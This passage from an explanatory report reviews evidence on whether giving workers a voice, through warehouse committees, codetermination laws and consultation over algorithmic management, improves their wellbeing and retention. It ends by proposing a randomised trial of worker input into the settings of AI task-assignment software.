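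Six months later, average distress was lower at the sites with committees than at the others. MIT Sloan's *Can giving low-wage workers more of a voice on the job improve…* describes the difference as small but statistically significant. The committees seemed to help men more than women. After 12 months, there was no significant difference in distress between the sites with committees and those without.

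Thielman reports that after six months, workers at sites with committees were 33 percent less likely to have moderate or severe distress. If 51 percent of the comparison group still had that level of distress, the share at the committee sites would be 34 percent. But researchers often calculate such figures from odds, the number of people with a problem divided by the number without it. A 33 percent reduction in the odds would leave about 41 percent of workers distressed. As with the burnout surveys of doctors, it is safer to rely on the change in the average.

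The number of workers surveyed makes the trial look more precise than it is. People in the same building share managers, shifts and a leaking roof, so their answers tend to be alike. Researchers allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which similar answers increase the sample a trial needs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people surveyed per site, and ρ measures how similar their answers are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' answers) to 1 (identical). When the researchers planned the trial, they assumed ρ would be 0.01. With an average of 176 people per site, this gives a design effect of 2.75, so 2,813 workers provide about as much information as 1,020 unrelated people. Some workers didn't answer every survey, so each comparison included fewer people.

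Kelly and colleagues had planned for 21 sites, which would have given them an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about half a point on the 24-point scale. With only 16, they were more likely to miss a benefit of that size, so the result at 12 months doesn't prove that the committees had stopped helping.

### Fewer people quit

The effect on turnover was clearer. In a talk summarised in The Shift Project's *March 2026 Shift Monthly Meeting* (2026), Kelly reported that workers' monthly probability of leaving fell by 1.3 percentage points at the committee sites in the year after randomisation, a 20 percent drop. That implies a fall from about 6.5 to 5.2 percent a month. If those rates held, 53 out of 100 workers would still be there after a year, instead of 45. The figures come from company records, so they don't depend on who answered a survey or how they felt that day.

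Lower turnover may also have hidden some of the benefit to mental health. Suppose the committee gives a stressed picker a reason to stay when she would otherwise have quit. She may be better off, but she also remains in the survey and raises her site's average distress. At a warehouse without a committee, she would have left, and a less tired newcomer might have answered in her place. Surveying workers after they leave would show how large this effect is.

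Injury records are also hard to interpret. Javadi (2025), in *Fulfillment for Whom*, found that sites with committees reported more injuries after the trial began. The increase was in minor injuries, and the number serious enough for compensation or time off did not change. Workers may have become more willing to report a cut or a sore wrist, which would be an improvement. But each site had few injuries, and leaving out particular sites changed the result.

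### Why the benefit may have faded

Siebach and colleagues suggest two reasons distress no longer differed after a year. Some warehouses had trouble keeping their committees running consistently. The company also launched other programmes on worker engagement and safety, which may have improved mental health at the comparison sites.

The timing is consistent with the explanation about weaker committees. Researchers helped to plan and run the meetings for the first two months, then handed them over during the next two. By the 12-month survey, the committees had been running themselves for about eight months, with a consultation roughly every other month. Kelly and colleagues had warned beforehand that managers under pressure to ship orders might not support the meetings, and that committee leaders might be promoted or leave. If a committee loses its leader and its meetings are often cancelled,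 it may be worse than having no committee, because workers will have hoped for change and made complaints for nothing.

Novelty could also explain the pattern. Workers may have been pleased to have a committee at first, then noticed that they still had the same targets. But turnover was lower over the whole year, so the committees probably did more than cheer people up for a few weeks. The survey invitations also described the research only in general terms and did not mention the committees, so workers had less reason than the doctors in the AI scribe trials to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

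### Earlier trials found little benefit

Earlier experiments make the warehouse result look less encouraging. *Effects of participatory organizational interventions on mental health and work performance* (Sakuraya, Iida and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies published by November 2022. In each study, researchers randomly assigned groups of workers, such as hospital wards or factory lines, to a programme in which staff helped improve their own working conditions. Eight studies provided enough data to combine. Poor mental health fell by an average of 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.10 to a rise of 0.03. Work performance and positive measures such as job satisfaction and work engagement hardly changed.

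These results make a large average benefit unlikely, though the evidence has serious weaknesses. The reviewers rated every study at high risk of bias, largely because workers reported on their own mental health and knew whether they were in the programme. Most of the combined figures also do not account for similarities between workers in the same workplace, so the true margin of error is probably wider.

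Some programmes helped. On Dutch cancer wards, teams met monthly for six months to work on the worst sources of stress, and became less exhausted and less detached from patients. After a 25-month programme in Danish preschools, staff took fewer short sick leaves, but their exhaustion, sleep and job satisfaction did not improve.

Some efforts to give workers a say in decisions seemed to do harm. Kitchen workers in Finnish schools, nurseries and nursing homes reported more stress and dissatisfaction after helping to redesign their work, although reorganisations at the same time may have been partly responsible. In a Norwegian trial, municipal employees became more exhausted, while workers in a shopping mall became less detached.

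Sakuraya and colleagues point out that participation can itself be an extra demand, since someone has to attend the workshops and carry out the plans. The warehouse committees avoided much of this. In a building with 200 full-time workers, a one-hour meeting of 14 people every two weeks takes less than 0.1 percent of all working time. The committee members do the extra work, and everyone else can use the new brooms. But most workers influence decisions only through a colleague, who may not share their priorities.

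### Agreeing on the design of a simulated system

Having a say in general working conditions is different from having a say in how software works. Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, came closer to testing a say in software with a laboratory experiment for the OECD in three German manufacturing firms. Participants used a computer simulation of an algorithmic management system whose design could affect both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed which features the system should have.

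They were able to agree on a design that, in their judgement, kept the firm's productivity gains and improved workers' jobs. This suggests that a firm can make concessions to workers without losing the benefits of the software. In an invented example, a team makes 100 parts a shift without software. A system that keeps everyone on the same task raises this to 110, but leaves people bored and sore. A version that lets them swap tasks every two hours produces 108. Workers may prefer this version even to having no software, and the firm still makes eight more parts a shift than before.

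But the firm could have had ten more. Whether it gives up the other two depends on how much it values healthier staff, or on whether the works council can hold up the system until the firm agrees. Consultation can find a better design, but the employer still needs a reason to choose it. German managers are used to negotiating with works councils, so the same discussion might go differently in an American warehouse.

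The experiment did not establish that anyone's wellbeing improved, because participants judged a simulation rather than working under the system for months, with real orders to fill and their own performance at stake. In real use, they might find that swapping tasks every two hours makes them lose concentration, or that a supervisor cancels the swaps whenever the line falls behind. Milanez calls for research with more participants, industries and countries.

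### What legal rights to a voice have achieved

Some countries require large employers to give workers a voice through codetermination, a legal right to take part in company decisions through a works council or seats on the board. These laws let researchers study the effects of worker voice without running a trial. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022) reviewed the evidence in *What Does Codetermination Do?* and found zero or small positive effects on workers and companies, though moderate gains in wages, job stability and productivity remained possible.

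A Finnish law is more directly comparable to the warehouse trial. From 1991, it gave employees of companies with at least 150 staff the right to representation on boards or advisory councils. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) compared how companies above and below that size changed. The law did not reduce the number of people who quit, and had at most small positive effects on workers' health, job security and ratings of their own jobs.

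Jäger and colleagues think the results are so modest partly because the laws give workers little real authority, and partly because countries with these laws often already have plenty of informal consultation. The second reason may explain why committees reduced turnover at Sigma but representation did not in Finland. Workers with no union and few ways to complain have more to gain from a new channel than workers who can already talk to a shop steward.

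These studies concern company decisions in general, and a seat on the board may have little influence on how a scheduling program ranks shifts. Works councils that negotiate over a particular system are more relevant to AI. Employee representatives at two similar telecommunications companies, one in Germany and one in Norway, used different legal rights to negotiate limits on algorithmic management in call centres. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) compares how works councils at three German technology companies tried to influence AI tools. *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025) covers such negotiations more widely.

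Case studies can show how representatives won an agreement, but not how much it reduced stress. In call centres, representatives can negotiate an agreement that managers will use call scores only for coaching. The 2002 British call-centre survey suggests that such an agreement would protect agents' mental health, but this evidence is indirect. A proper test would measure exhaustion before and after the agreement took effect, both at the call centre with the agreement and at similar ones without one.

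### Better systems, being heard or better employers

In surveys, workers whose employers consult them are usually better off. The OECD found that training and consultation were both associated with better outcomes for workers when companies introduced AI. In the Nordic survey, influence seemed to protect workers' autonomy but didn't seem to reduce their stress reliably. Consulted workers might be better off for at least three reasons, which have different implications for what an employer should do. One way to tell these reasons apart is to ask what would happen if the employer took a system improved through consultation and copied it to another site without consulting anyone there.

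| Why consulted workers may be better off | What would happen at the other site |
|---|---|
| Their ideas improved the system | Workers there would benefit too, if their jobs were similar |
| They felt that someone listened to them | Workers there would benefit much less |
| Good employers are more likely to consult | The result would depend on how that site's managers treated people in other ways |

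Employers that consult their staff may also pay more and train their managers well, which probably explains part of the survey results. Such differences can't easily explain the results of the warehouse trial, where committees were assigned at random to sites within one company. They are also less of a problem in the Finnish study, since the law applied to good and bad employers alike. The effects on wellbeing in both studies were small or short-lived, which suggests that surveys overstate the effect of consultation.

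Some evidence suggests that the way employers listen matters. Thielman reports that Sigma also put kiosks in the break rooms of many of the same warehouses, where workers could privately type complaints that went straight to management. The kiosks had no effect on turnover. Kelly thinks the committees worked because seeing colleagues solve problems showed workers that the company respected them, even if they never attended a meeting.

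The comparison doesn't prove that feeling heard kept people from leaving. A kiosk only collects complaints, whereas the committees also devised solutions and put them into practice, so workers may have stayed because somebody listened or because training improved. Either way, an employer is unlikely to benefit from collecting suggestions that nobody acts on.

For AI, however, the distinction matters. If workers benefit because their ideas improve the software, a vendor could design a good system with one group of workers and sell it to many employers, but if they benefit mainly from having a say, workers in each workplace need one. The riders in Kyung's field experiment felt more autonomous when they could choose among the algorithm's recommendations, although they hadn't designed the system. This suggests that a well-designed system can help people feel more autonomous even if they had no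 part in making it. The experiment did not test whether designing it themselves would have helped the riders more.

### The trial that is still missing

None of this research compares the same AI system at randomly chosen sites with and without rights for workers to shape its design. Such a trial could use software that assigns tasks in warehouses, because it has many settings that affect people's day. Each site would get the same product and the same updates, but the settings would come from different people:

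- **Management decides.** Managers and the vendor choose the settings as they normally would.
- **Workers share the decision.** Elected workers and managers must agree on the settings before the launch, including the order of tasks, the targets and what managers may do with the scores. Either side can reopen the agreement every six months, and a neutral chair settles disputes.
- **Copied settings.** The site gets whatever a similar site with shared decisions has agreed, including later changes, but its own workers have no say.

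If workers did equally well with copied settings and shared decisions, better design would be the likely explanation. If they did better where they shared the decision, having a say might itself be good for them, or the copied settings might suit their building less well. The researchers would therefore need to ask which settings caused problems.

The trial should last at least two years, long enough for the novelty to wear off, for managers to try raising targets and for committees to lose their first leaders. Researchers would measure distress and exhaustion, but also autonomy and sense of agency, which a say in the software might improve without reducing the workload. They would also have to record every change to the settings. Otherwise, they would count a site where management ignored the agreement as a failure of worker design.

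Keeping track of the workers would be difficult because, at Sigma's rates of turnover, only 20 to 28 percent of the original staff would still be there after two years. Researchers would need to survey newcomers as well as people who had left, and analyse each group separately.

The trial would also have to be much larger than the one at Sigma. Detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two groups takes about 710 people in each, by rule of thumb. If 100 people answered at each site, and answers within a site were as similar as the Sigma researchers had assumed, the design effect would roughly double this to 1,415 per group. The trial would then need 15 sites for each of the three arrangements, or 45 in total. Detecting a difference of 0.10 would take 96 sites in total.

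Few employers have that many comparable sites, and fewer would promise to accept settings they might dislike. Researchers would probably need several companies, or a government willing to pay for the trial. The trial would be easier to run in the United States than in Germany, where an employer can't withhold a works council's legal rights for an experiment.
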